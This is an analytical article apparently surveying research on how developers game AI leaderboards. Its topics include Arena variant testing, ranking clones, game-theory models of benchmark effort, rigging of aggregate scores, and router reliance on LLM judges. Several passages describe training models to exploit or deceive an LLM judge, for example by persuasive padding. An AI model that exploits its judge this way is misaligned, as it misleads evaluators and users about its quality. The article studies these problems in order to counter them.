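Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the live site without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so ordinary luck is enough to separate them by several ranks.

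The researchers then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3 percent of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version to the other.

### Unequal access to Arena's data

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. When Arena sends a visitor's prompt to a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep the prompt. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20 percent of the data involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Another 41 fully open-source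 models received 8.9 percent.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while no Reka model took part in more than 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, close to the combined 38.6 percent for the paper's two open categories, so the two sides disagree more about whether the split is fair than about the numbers.

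Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. Retiring models can distort the ranking if visitors' requests change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent, so a multilingual model retired early would have missed votes on the prompts that suited it best. In a simulation with four models and a gradual shift from one type of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

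Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because visitors repeat themselves. Cohere received 7.3 percent of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying the share of Arena data in a training set of fixed size. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

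| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed benchmark with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena. The objection is fair, but because an LLM did the judging, the result is also the study's most direct evidence about LLM judges.

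Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model improved for users. MMLU is a weak measure of how well a model handles chat requests, and training on real requests may have made the model better at answering them. A test on chat requests from another source would have been a better check.

### Arena's testing rules

Singh and colleagues urged Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit each developer to a small number at a time, such as three. They also accused it of favoring a few large companies under an unstated policy. Arena answered that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

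Arena also said its policy had been public since March 2024. That policy, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, said the leaderboard would include only models that outsiders could use. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets no fixed limit on the number of variants a developer can test and mentions only "our system's constraints". Arena tests an unreleased model under a codename until the model has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, then shares the results privately with the developer. A developer can therefore still test many variants and publish only one score.

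Some of Arena's rules limit the benefit. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This removes most of the luck, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

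Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 30 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already included these rules. It also let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) for the test of a public model. The later version does not mention this option.

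Arena also now gives each model a rank with no ties, next to a range showing the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. Two identical copies of a model would usually have overlapping ranges, but a developer can still advertise the single rank.

### Why the standard ranking rewards clones

Hays and colleagues study clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model that a developer openly enters as separate competitors. In their analysis, developers want to rank first on lists that matter to them, such as lists of all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price. A developer gains if any of its entries comes first, so a low-scoring clone does not hurt the developer.

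A clone has two effects. The "lottery ticket" effect is the extra chance of a lucky score, because each clone receives its own votes. The "new competitor" effect is the change in the other models' records when they face the clone. A strong clone takes wins from rivals but also from the original, so this effect can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that the second effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes.

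They conclude that the standard Bradley-Terry ranking rewards clones. They prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, adding a clone raises a developer's expected payoff if both the developer and its rivals have a real chance of winning a list that matters. Rivals need a chance because a developer that is certain to win gains nothing from a clone. They assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Earlier work had found problems with clones when groups of voters had different tastes, but here random error alone causes them.

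The proof overstates the gain, however. One step relies on the claim that the original and the clone both finish ahead of every rival no more often than they would if their results were independent. With two equally good developers, that would be at most one time in four, but it is actually one in three, because a rival with unlucky votes tends to lose to both. The clone therefore raises the developer's chance of first place by 17 percentage points in this example, not the 25 or more that the proof implies. The gain is still positive, and the paper's simulations don't depend on this step.

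Hays and colleagues simulated votes by treating Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and using the average number of votes per pair on each leaderboard. They then added up to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the best rank among them. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on leaderboards such as coding and expert prompts, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, perhaps because they had fewer close rivals. Models near the top also had little room to rise.

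### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a different ranking method, called You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each developer submits its models along with a list that ranks them from best to worst.
2. People vote on pairs of answers as before, and the platform calculates Bradley-Terry scores.
3. For each model, the platform looks at its score and the scores of all models that the developer listed above it. The model receives the lowest of these scores.
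4. The platform ranks all developers' models by the corrected scores. If two models from one developer tie, it follows the developer's list.

Suppose a developer lists its models in the order A, B, C.

| Model | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1490 | 1490 |
| B | 1510 | 1490 |
| C | 1480 | 1480 |

The votes put B above A, which contradicts the developer's list, so B drops to A's score. If A and B are clones, the standard ranking would credit the developer with the luckier score, 1510, but under You-Rank-We-Rank its best score is 1490. The developer would have received 1510 if it had listed B first, but it had to choose before the votes came in, when it couldn't know which clone would be luckier. Its best score therefore comes from a single draw, as if it had entered one copy, and the platform doesn't need to know which models are clones.

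Hays and colleagues prove that a developer who enters each distinct model once can gain only a little by doing anything else. They describe the limit on this gain as O(1/√s), where *s* is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. However, the lemma behind the proof contains another term, of order 1/√m for *m* models, which more votes don't reduce. The full guarantee therefore needs many models as well as many votes. In the simulations, clones brought almost no gain on average, though a few models rose by up to about two places through the new competitor effect.

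The method can also make the ranking more accurate. If all developers rank their own models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, the corrected rankings were closer to the true order on all six leaderboards tested. They usually stayed closer when developers made mistakes in their lists, unless they made very many.

These results rest on several assumptions. Voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and every pair of models receives the same number of votes. Differences in strength between models stay within a fixed limit, and each developer has a limited number of distinct models. Developers care only about first place on their chosen lists and enter their models before voting starts.

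The correction resists clones even if developers rank their own models untruthfully, but it improves accuracy only if the rankings are truthful, and developers sometimes have a reason to lie. Suppose a developer has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and its only chance of topping a leaderboard is with the open model on the leaderboard for open models. If the developer truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will pull the open one down too, so ranking the open model first is safer. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which might confuse users. Another version applies the correction only when the models' margins of error overlap, so that a mistaken ranking can't override clear evidence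 from the votes.

The hardest assumption to meet on a site like Arena is that all models enter at once. A developer could enter one clone, wait for its score, add another at the top of its list, and repeat this until one did well. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work. The correction also applies only within one developer's list, so it would miss clones entered under another company's name.

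### Many variants in front of an LLM judge

An LLM-judged benchmark also has random error, partly because it uses only a sample of possible prompts. But a developer gains less from submitting exact clones to a benchmark than to Arena. On Arena, different visitors test each clone, so chance affects each score separately. On a benchmark, the clones answer the same prompts, so an easy selection helps them equally. Their scores differ only because of randomness in their answers and in the judge's scoring.

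Reporting the best of many variants can raise the win rate much more when the variants succeed on different prompts. Suppose a developer has 20 variants, each with a true win rate of 50 percent against a reference model. On a sample of 500 prompts, each variant's measured win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the variants' results were unrelated, the highest measured win rate would average about 54 percent. In practice, the variants would mostly succeed and fail on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the highest would average about 52 percent, although the variant that achieved it is no better than the others.

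On Arena, new votes gradually remove this kind of luck. But on a benchmark with fixed, public prompts, a developer can score its variants with the same prompts and judge, then submit the best one. The official test reuses those prompts and that judge, so most of the luck remains in the published score.

The developer can do this without the operator's help. Testing 20 variants on Arena takes at least 20,000 human votes, and Arena's operators know how many variants they have tested. With an LLM judge and a 500-prompt benchmark, testing 20 variants takes 10,000 automated verdicts, which the developer can collect in private, so the benchmark's operator can't enforce a limit on the number of tests. You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't help either, because the developer submits only the winning variant and its list therefore has just one entry.

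Keeping the prompts secret would force the developer to test on its own prompts, and luck on those wouldn't carry over to the official score. But the judge's systematic preferences would carry over, so a developer that tests 20 variants can still find the one whose style the judge scores highest.

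## Why rivals spend effort on the score instead of on quality

Testing 20 variants against a judge takes staff time and computing power that a developer could have used to build a better model. So does all other benchmark-specific effort, meaning work that raises the score on one evaluation without a matching gain in general ability. The usual example is training a model on data that resembles the benchmark's tasks. Benchmark rules often don't forbid such training, which differs from training on leaked test questions.

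Whether a developer gains from spending effort on the score depends on what its rivals do, so *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, ICML 2026) models a leaderboard as a game between developers. The model covers any benchmark on which developers can raise their scores this way, though it doesn't include an LLM judge.

### The game

Each developer has a model with a fixed latent quality, θ. In this paper, latent quality means general capability. The developers know the quality of every model, but the evaluator does not. Each developer then chooses an amount *e* of benchmark-specific effort without seeing what the others choose. The model's score, v(θ, e), depends on its quality and on the effort. The developer's payoff is

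payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its effort.

The reward stands for the users, sales and publicity that a high rank brings. It depends only on rank, so a developer that wins by a tenth of a point gets the same reward as one that wins by ten points. Effort raises the score but does not change quality (θ), so users gain nothing from it.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt make three assumptions about scores. At equal effort, the better model scores higher. Each extra unit of effort raises the score by less than the one before, until the score levels off. The extra effort a weaker model needs to reach the same score as a stronger one never shrinks as that score rises. If the weaker model needs 100 more training steps than the stronger one to reach 80 percent, it needs at least 100 more than the stronger one to reach 85 percent.

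An outcome is stable if no developer could do better by changing its own effort while the others kept theirs the same. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

### Why a stable ranking is a correct one

Chen, Zhang and Hardt prove that any stable outcome ranks the models by latent quality, apart from ties. Suppose a weaker model, B, ranked above a stronger one, A. B's developer must be spending effort to stay ahead, so the higher rank must be worth that effort. But A's developer could match B's score with no more effort than B's developer spends, because it starts with a better model. A's developer would then have a reason to overtake B, so the outcome would not be stable.

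If ties go to the better model, no developer spends anything on gaming the score in a stable outcome. The developer in last place cannot fall any further, so it saves money by spending nothing. The developer just above it then has no need to spend either, since its better model wins without help. The same reasoning applies up to first place. A stable leaderboard in this game is therefore correct because nobody is gaming it, but the theorem does not guarantee that a leaderboard will be stable, which makes the result less reassuring than it first appears.

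### A contest that never settles

Suppose model A leads model B by 1 point before either developer puts effort into raising its score. First place is worth 10 units of effort, second place is worth nothing, and ties go to A. Developers can add only whole points, and each point takes 1 unit of effort. The table shows each developer's successive best responses to the other.

| Move | A's spending | B's spending | A's score | B's score | First place |
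|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| B overtakes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| A draws level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| B overtakes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| (several more rounds) | | | | | |
| A draws level | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | A |
| B gives up | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | A |
| A stops spending | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |

B gives up because overtaking A again would take 10 points, and the effort would equal the value of first place. Once B has stopped, A's 8 points are wasted, so A stops too. Both developers are then back at the start, where B can again win a prize of 10 with an effort of 2, so no pair of fixed efforts is stable.

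Now suppose that each point takes 12 units of effort. Even tying with A would take B more effort than first place is worth, and A would win the tie anyway. So B puts no effort into its score, A has no reason to either, and the better model stays in first place.

The leaderboard is stable if, for every model below first place, the extra reward for overtaking the next model up is no greater than the effort required. If the reward is greater than the effort at even one place in the ranking, no stable outcome exists.

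The theorem in *Leaderboard Incentives* applies only to benchmarks on which some developer can overtake a neighbor for a reward worth more than the effort, but the abstract claims that current benchmarks in general create games with no Nash equilibrium. Chen, Zhang and Hardt did not measure rewards or effort on any real leaderboard, so the general claim depends on how common such benchmarks are. They are probably very common. Scores bunch together on old benchmarks that most models nearly solve and on new ones that are too hard for all of them, and a small gain can then move a model up a place. Large rewards for crossing a single line, such as the one between first and second place, also make overtaking worth the effort. If rewards fall gradually from rank to rank, developers gain less by overtaking.

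The theorem also covers only fixed choices of effort. If developers can randomize their effort and raise their scores by fractions of a point, the example with a price of 1 does have an equilibrium, which follows from the standard analysis of an all-pay auction, where losing bidders also pay. A spends a random amount up to 9, averaging 4.05, and B spends a random amount up to 10, averaging 4.95. Together they use up nine-tenths of the value of first place on average. B comes first 49.5 percent of the time, so even in equilibrium the leaderboard is hardly better than a coin toss at finding the better model.

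### How tune-before-test changes the price

In 2025, Zhang, Hardt and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo proposed a protocol called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same task data before scoring it. They argued that this makes rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds an argument about what developers will do if they know the evaluator will tune every model.

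In the example, common tuning raises the effort needed to gain a point from 1 to 12. The earliest training produces the largest gains per step, and the evaluator now gives those gains to everyone. A developer that wants to get ahead has to train further, where each step adds less. In the curves that Chen, Zhang and Hardt fitted to their experiments, effort (*e*) enters through the logarithm of 1 + *e*. The first 100 training steps raise this term from 0 to 4.6. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, another 100 steps raise it by only 0.03.

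Increasing the amount of common tuning provably never reduces the effort a developer needs to overtake a rival. Once there is enough tuning to make overtaking unprofitable everywhere in the ranking, developers put no effort into the score and the models rank by quality. Tuning costs the evaluator money, so the best amount is the smallest that produces this ranking.

Their case study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers used size as a stand-in for latent quality. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its accuracy. They then calculated the fewest extra steps any model would need to overtake the next larger one. The minimum was 18 steps without common tuning and 384,668 after 3,000 steps of common tuning.

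That last number is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the length of the actual training runs, so it shows only that overtaking would take a great deal of training. The assumptions held on most of the eight other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one however long it trained, so the ranking would be stable without any common tuning. Chen, Zhang and Hardt point out that real competitors are closer in quality than these models are. That makes the problem more realistic, but it also means a real leaderboard might need more tuning than the case study suggests.

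A further difficulty is that the game leaves out random error. If common tuning brings all the models close to their highest possible scores, the remaining gaps may be smaller than the differences caused by chance in the choice of test questions. Developers would then have little reason to train for the benchmark, but the published order of close rivals could still be wrong.

### Closed models and tasks without an answer key

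To use tune-before-test, an evaluator must be able to train every model on the leaderboard. It can download and train open-weight models such as Qwen2.5 itself. A company that keeps its weights private would have to hand them over or do the tuning on its own servers. If the company did the tuning, the evaluator could not easily check that it had used only the agreed data and number of steps. Companies' training methods also differ, so 3,000 steps at one might not be equivalent to 3,000 steps at another.

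A weaker version would put the same solved examples into every model's prompt, which also works with closed models. That might cancel the advantage of knowing the benchmark's format in advance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that further training would no longer be worth the effort.

Tuning also changes what the score measures. Chen, Zhang and Hardt acknowledge that tuning may blur the difference between a model's general ability and its capacity to adapt during the evaluation. The tuned score may well be more useful to a company that will train the model on its own data anyway, but a customer who uses the model as released never sees the tuned version.

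Winogrande has a correct answer to every question, so the evaluator knows what to train the models on. Open-ended tasks, such as creative writing or advice, are harder because the evaluator would have to choose examples of good answers or train the models against the judge.

Good examples could cancel some of the judge's superficial preferences, such as a preference for headings, by giving every model the same bonus. But training against the judge would teach every model to exploit it, and the experiments described earlier conflict with the theorem's assumptions. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gains from deceiving gpt-oss-120b sped up late in training instead of leveling off, so an evaluator who ended training after 700 steps would have stopped each developer just when more training would have raised its score most. The same training raised the Llama model far above the two Qwen models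 on Arena-Hard-V2, although nothing suggests it was a better model.

If the judge can be exploited, a wrong ranking can be stable. In the earlier example, where each point costs 1, say B's developer knows a trick that adds 20 points and costs 2, but A's developer doesn't. B's developer uses the trick, and B scores 20. A's developer would have to spend 19 to draw level for a prize worth 10, so it spends nothing. B's developer keeps using the trick because B would lose first place without it. The weaker model therefore stays on top until A's developer learns the trick or the evaluator fixes the judge.

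### When effort can also improve the model

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) lets developers respond to competition by building something better, which Chen, Zhang and Hardt's game does not. It studies contests such as those on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Each team divides its effort between creative work, which the organizer wants because it will be useful beyond the contest, and mechanical work, which only improves the result on the contest's own task. With passenger data, for example, creative work might mean extracting titles such as "Doctor" from names as a clue to age and social status, while mechanical work might mean trying hundreds of settings for a standard method and keeping the best. Entering many variants or clones of a language model would also count as mechanical work.

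A team's expected score is

expected score = gain from creative effort (larger for abler teams) + gain from mechanical effort (the same for all teams).

The contest is more stable than Chen, Zhang and Hardt's game because the actual score includes random error and teams do not know one another's ability. Qiu, Yu and Xu prove that an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists. When scores are noisy, a tiny increase in effort only slightly improves a team's chance of a higher rank, rather than securing a whole prize. Real benchmark scores are also noisy, and developers are rarely sure how good their rivals' next models will be. A steady state in which many developers waste some effort may therefore describe real leaderboards better than the endless cycle in the table.

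Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking by comparing each team's effort in the contest with what it would do if there were no prizes. A team is hacking if the contest leads it to do more mechanical work but no more creative work. They find that teams below a certain level of ability hack and more capable teams do not.

They also find that steeper prizes, with larger gaps between ranks, reduce the number of teams that hack. Suppose successive units of mechanical effort add 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, while each unit of creative effort adds 3.5 points for a moderately able team. If the prizes justify only two units of effort, the team spends both on mechanical work. If larger prizes justify four units, it spends the other two on creative work, because a third unit of mechanical effort would add only 3 points. A weak team that gains half a point from each unit of creative effort would spend all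 four on mechanical work.

This seems to contradict Chen, Zhang and Hardt's conclusion that large gaps between rewards cause the problem. But all effort in their game is wasteful, so larger rewards can only increase waste. Language-model developers can also do useful work, so larger rewards probably increase both kinds of effort. Qiu and colleagues' definition of hacking misses some of the resulting waste, because a team that doubles both its creative and its mechanical effort does not count as hacking, even though the extra mechanical work benefits nobody else.

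Qiu and colleagues tested the model on data from Kaggle contests and report that the evidence supports their predictions. In a revised version of the paper, they classify the techniques in about 1,500 scripts that participants shared publicly. Shared code was available for only about 3 percent of the entries in their data, and teams that share their code may differ from those that don't. In the revised version, they also consider AI tools that make mechanical work more productive. Without prizes, such tools lead more people to do only mechanical work. In a contest, the effect could go either way, because everyone has to reach a higher score and mechanical work alone may not be enough.

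Two differences limit the lessons that the operator of a shared judge can draw from this contest model. First, a contest organizer can widen the gaps between its prizes, but a leaderboard operator can only slightly influence how many customers the top AI model attracts, for instance by publishing ranges of ranks instead of single ranks. Second, finding a judge's weaknesses may take ingenuity, so the most able developers could be the best at it, whereas in the contest model ability helps only with creative work that the organizer wants.

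A related paper, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), applies this kind of analysis to whether competition makes rival models more alike.

### Tasks the evaluator does not know about

A benchmark can also misdirect effort by omitting tasks that matter to users. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, considers an evaluator who has tests for only some of these tasks. The developer may know about some of the others, perhaps from its own private tests.

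Suppose users care equally about coding, writing, legal questions and medical questions, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and writing. If it publishes which tasks it tests, developers gain nothing on the benchmark by improving legal or medical answers. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests that leaves out some of the tasks users need can guarantee the best result for them.

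The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep its list of tasks secret and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then does best by improving the model on whatever it thinks might come up. If it believes all four subjects are equally likely, it will work on all four, including the two the evaluator has no test for. The method works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The closer the developer's beliefs about the test are to users' actual needs, the smaller the possible loss to users.

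Secrecy wears off if the evaluator reveals the tasks it has used. After *t* rounds with *k* tasks in each, the developer has seen *kt* tasks. If there are *N* possible tasks and the developer's beliefs matched users' needs at the start, the upper limit on the loss to users is proportional to

kt / (kt + N).

With 400 possible tasks and eight in each round, the limit reaches 17 percent of its maximum after ten rounds and 50 percent after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the increase, but a score based on fewer tasks is less reliable.

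Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep widening the range of tasks it tests. It can use user complaints, failure reports and regular audits to find missing tasks, then add tests for those and similar tasks. New questions of the same kind would not be enough, because the developer would still learn which kinds of task are never tested.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from the models' results and let the evaluator know only about tasks that used four of them. When the evaluator added no new kinds of tasks, the loss to users grew throughout the 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator did add new kinds, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and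 adding new kinds slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Adding new kinds quickly may be hard in practice. They note that HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year.

The paper models only one developer, so it leaves out competition between rivals. It also assumes that a model's score on a task equals its true performance on that task. With an LLM judge, secret tasks have the same weakness as secret prompts, because the judge's systematic preferences still apply to them. Adding medical tasks to coding tasks doesn't help either if the same judge scores both.

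### How many datasets a developer must train on

Many benchmarks combine results from dozens of datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of these datasets a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. The paper uses social choice theory, the study of voting rules. It treats each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset as bribing that voter to move one candidate up.

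Under some voting rules, including the average win rate, finding the cheapest set of voters to bribe is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because benchmarks are small enough for ordinary software to find the exact answer. Gordienko and colleagues therefore calculated the number of datasets for every model on MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table gives the median across models.

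| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of datasets against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average score is fairly easy to rig because a large gain on one dataset can make up for small deficits on many. If a model trails the leader by an average of 4 points on ten datasets, it needs 40 more points in total to catch up, and it can get them by gaining 25 on one dataset and 15 on another. The average win rate instead averages the share of rivals that a model beats on each dataset. Once the model beats every rival on a dataset, further gains there don't raise its win rate, so the developer has to improve its results on another dataset.

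The medians describe a typical model, which starts far from the top. Strong models can need much less rigging to reach first place. Under the average score, three of the 22 models on MMLU (14 percent) could be first after training on at most five subjects. Under the average win rate, one model (5 percent) could, and it must be the one already in first place.

A model's average win rate depends on which other models are on the list, so two models can change places when a third is added. HELM used average win rate at first but switched to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason.

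Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score on it and doesn't hurt its performance elsewhere. They also assume that rivals don't respond, whereas Chen, Zhang and Hardt's game is entirely about those responses. These assumptions favor the cheating developer, so real cheating would usually take more datasets than the table suggests.

If one LLM judge scores all 24 tasks, a developer that learns to exploit it may raise its model's results on all of them at once, without having seen any of the questions. The average win rate would then give little protection against this, because the model could overtake its rivals on every task with the same method. Treating each dataset as a separate obstacle is more reasonable when each has its own answer key.

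## How scores become traffic, and whether rival models grow alike

The game-theory models above assume that higher scores bring in users. Without that effect, a developer gains nothing from scoring well with a judge. The more strongly usage responds to scores, the more reason developers have to exploit a judge, and the more the judge's errors affect which models people use and which kinds developers build next.

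### Whether usage follows scores

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and publishes how many tokens each model processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these counts with companies' usage on Microsoft Azure and benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. It found that a high score was far from enough to attract heavy use. Programming relied on models with scores near the top, but much weaker models dominated role-play and translation, and models with similar scores led in different uses. Open-source models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 percent.

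New releases did not always take customers from rivals either. Anthropic's new Sonnet models drew usage mainly from older Sonnet models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), estimates that a price change affects switching between two open models, or between two closed ones, about 15 times as much as switching between an open model and a closed one. A developer whose open model overtakes a closed one may therefore win few of the closed model's users, which fits Hays and colleagues' assumption that developers care about separate lists for different kinds of model.

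People who distrust leaderboards may still use them to shorten the list of models to try. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. They relied more on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model, though those recommendations may also have started from a leaderboard. Eight researchers are too few to show how common these habits are.

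None of these studies isolates the effect of a score on usage. A good new model tends to score well and satisfy users, so scores and usage would rise together even if nobody read the leaderboard. A better test would compare usage before and after a score changed while the model stayed the same. Arena's switch to an LLM judge on its agent leaderboard in October 2026 offers such a case.

Token counts are also an awkward measure of success. OpenRouter cautions that they show how much text a model processes, not how many people use it or how good it is, and that some models are wordier than others. A developer that trains its model to write long answers to score better with a judge will therefore also appear to gain usage, even if the number of requests stays the same.

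### Where a judge's error enters a router

A router can send traffic to a model without any person looking at a score. Many routers choose before any model has written an answer, using a rule such as

choose the model with the highest (predicted quality − λ × predicted cost),

where λ sets how much the router cares about cost. If a judge supplied the scores that the router learned from, the judge's systematic errors become part of the predicted quality. Suppose two models cost the same and have true quality of 0.80 and 0.78 on some type of query. If the judge overrates the second by 0.03, the router sends it every query of that type. On a leaderboard, the same error would put the second model ahead by only 0.01.

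Other routers evaluate finished answers. In one design, several models answer the same prompt and the router keeps the answer with the highest score. This requires the judge to choose among answers to one prompt, which GPT-5 did badly in Landesberg's test. A developer can also put text aimed at the judge in the answer, which is impossible when the router receives only the query.

In a cascade, a query goes on to the stronger model only if the judge rejects the cheap model's answer. Suppose 60 percent of the cheap model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. The cheap model then keeps 54 + 12 = 66 percent of the traffic. If its developer trains it to write more persuasively, so that the judge accepts half of its bad answers, its share rises to 74 percent. All of the added traffic is queries that the cheap model answered badly and that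 would otherwise have gone to the stronger model.

### Commercial routers against a random mix

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested how well commercial routers choose models. They graded 26 models on 800 queries in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. In late August 2026, they sent the queries to six routers in 14 settings and recorded which model each router picked. They then generated and graded the answers themselves, so that costs and accuracy were comparable.

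The baseline was a router that ignores the query and picks at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Its cost depends on the odds of picking each model. If one model costs $10 per thousand queries and the other $100, sending a third of the queries to the expensive one costs $40 per thousand. Wang and colleagues set the odds so that the baseline spent the same amount as each commercial router, then compared accuracy.

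| Router (settings tested) | How it chooses | Points below the random mix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (6) | Models that users chose most for similar tasks in the past week | 2.0 to 8.8 |
| Azure Model Router (2) | Estimated result for the query | 2.2 to 8.4 |
| Not Diamond (2) | Estimated performance and cost | 4.1 to 8.8 |
| vLLM Semantic Router (1) | Best past accuracy in the query's category | 1.0 |
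| Nadir (2) | Two or three tiers of Claude models | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| OrcaRouter (1) | Learns from the traffic it handles | 10.5 |

No router beat the random mix. All did worse by more than the margin of error except the vLLM router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data.

Part of the explanation is that routers barely respond to difficulty. A router designed to get the most correct answers per dollar gains little by sending the hardest queries to the best model. Under a standard logistic model of test results, a strong model might solve a moderately hard query 73 percent of the time and a weak one 27 percent, so choosing the strong model gains 46 points. On a much harder query, the same two models might succeed 5 and 1 percent of the time, a gain of only 4 points. Queries with short answers are also cheaper to send to an expensive model, so a router can get more correct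 answers per dollar by using the strong model for them, even though they tend to be easier.

Which models were used mattered more than which queries went to each one. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less. Even a router with perfect information about each query's difficulty would have gained at most 1 point from having more than two models available. Wang and colleagues' router, which responds to difficulty, did no better than the random mix. They also found only weak signs that models specialize, which counts against the expert orchestration proposal, in which small teams win traffic by being the best at one thing.

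Most of the routers tested sent nearly all queries from a given benchmark to the same model, regardless of difficulty. If routers assign whole categories this way, a judge error just large enough to swap the top two models in a category can move most of that category's traffic. The study did not test routing by a judge's scores, however, because nearly all the queries had answers that a program or an answer key could check.

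Lai and colleagues' platform tests routers on open-ended requests, using people's preferences instead of an answer key. Each router picks a model, and the user sees anonymous answers from the two models with the most picks. The routers that picked the model the user prefers get credit. This provides a check on routers that learned from a judge, but a router that is alone in picking the best model gets no credit, because the user never sees that model's answer.

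### A model of investment across capabilities

If scores do bring traffic, they may also influence what developers build. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen study developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and writing. Each has its own production function, which describes how much capability it gets for its investment. A developer's payoff is

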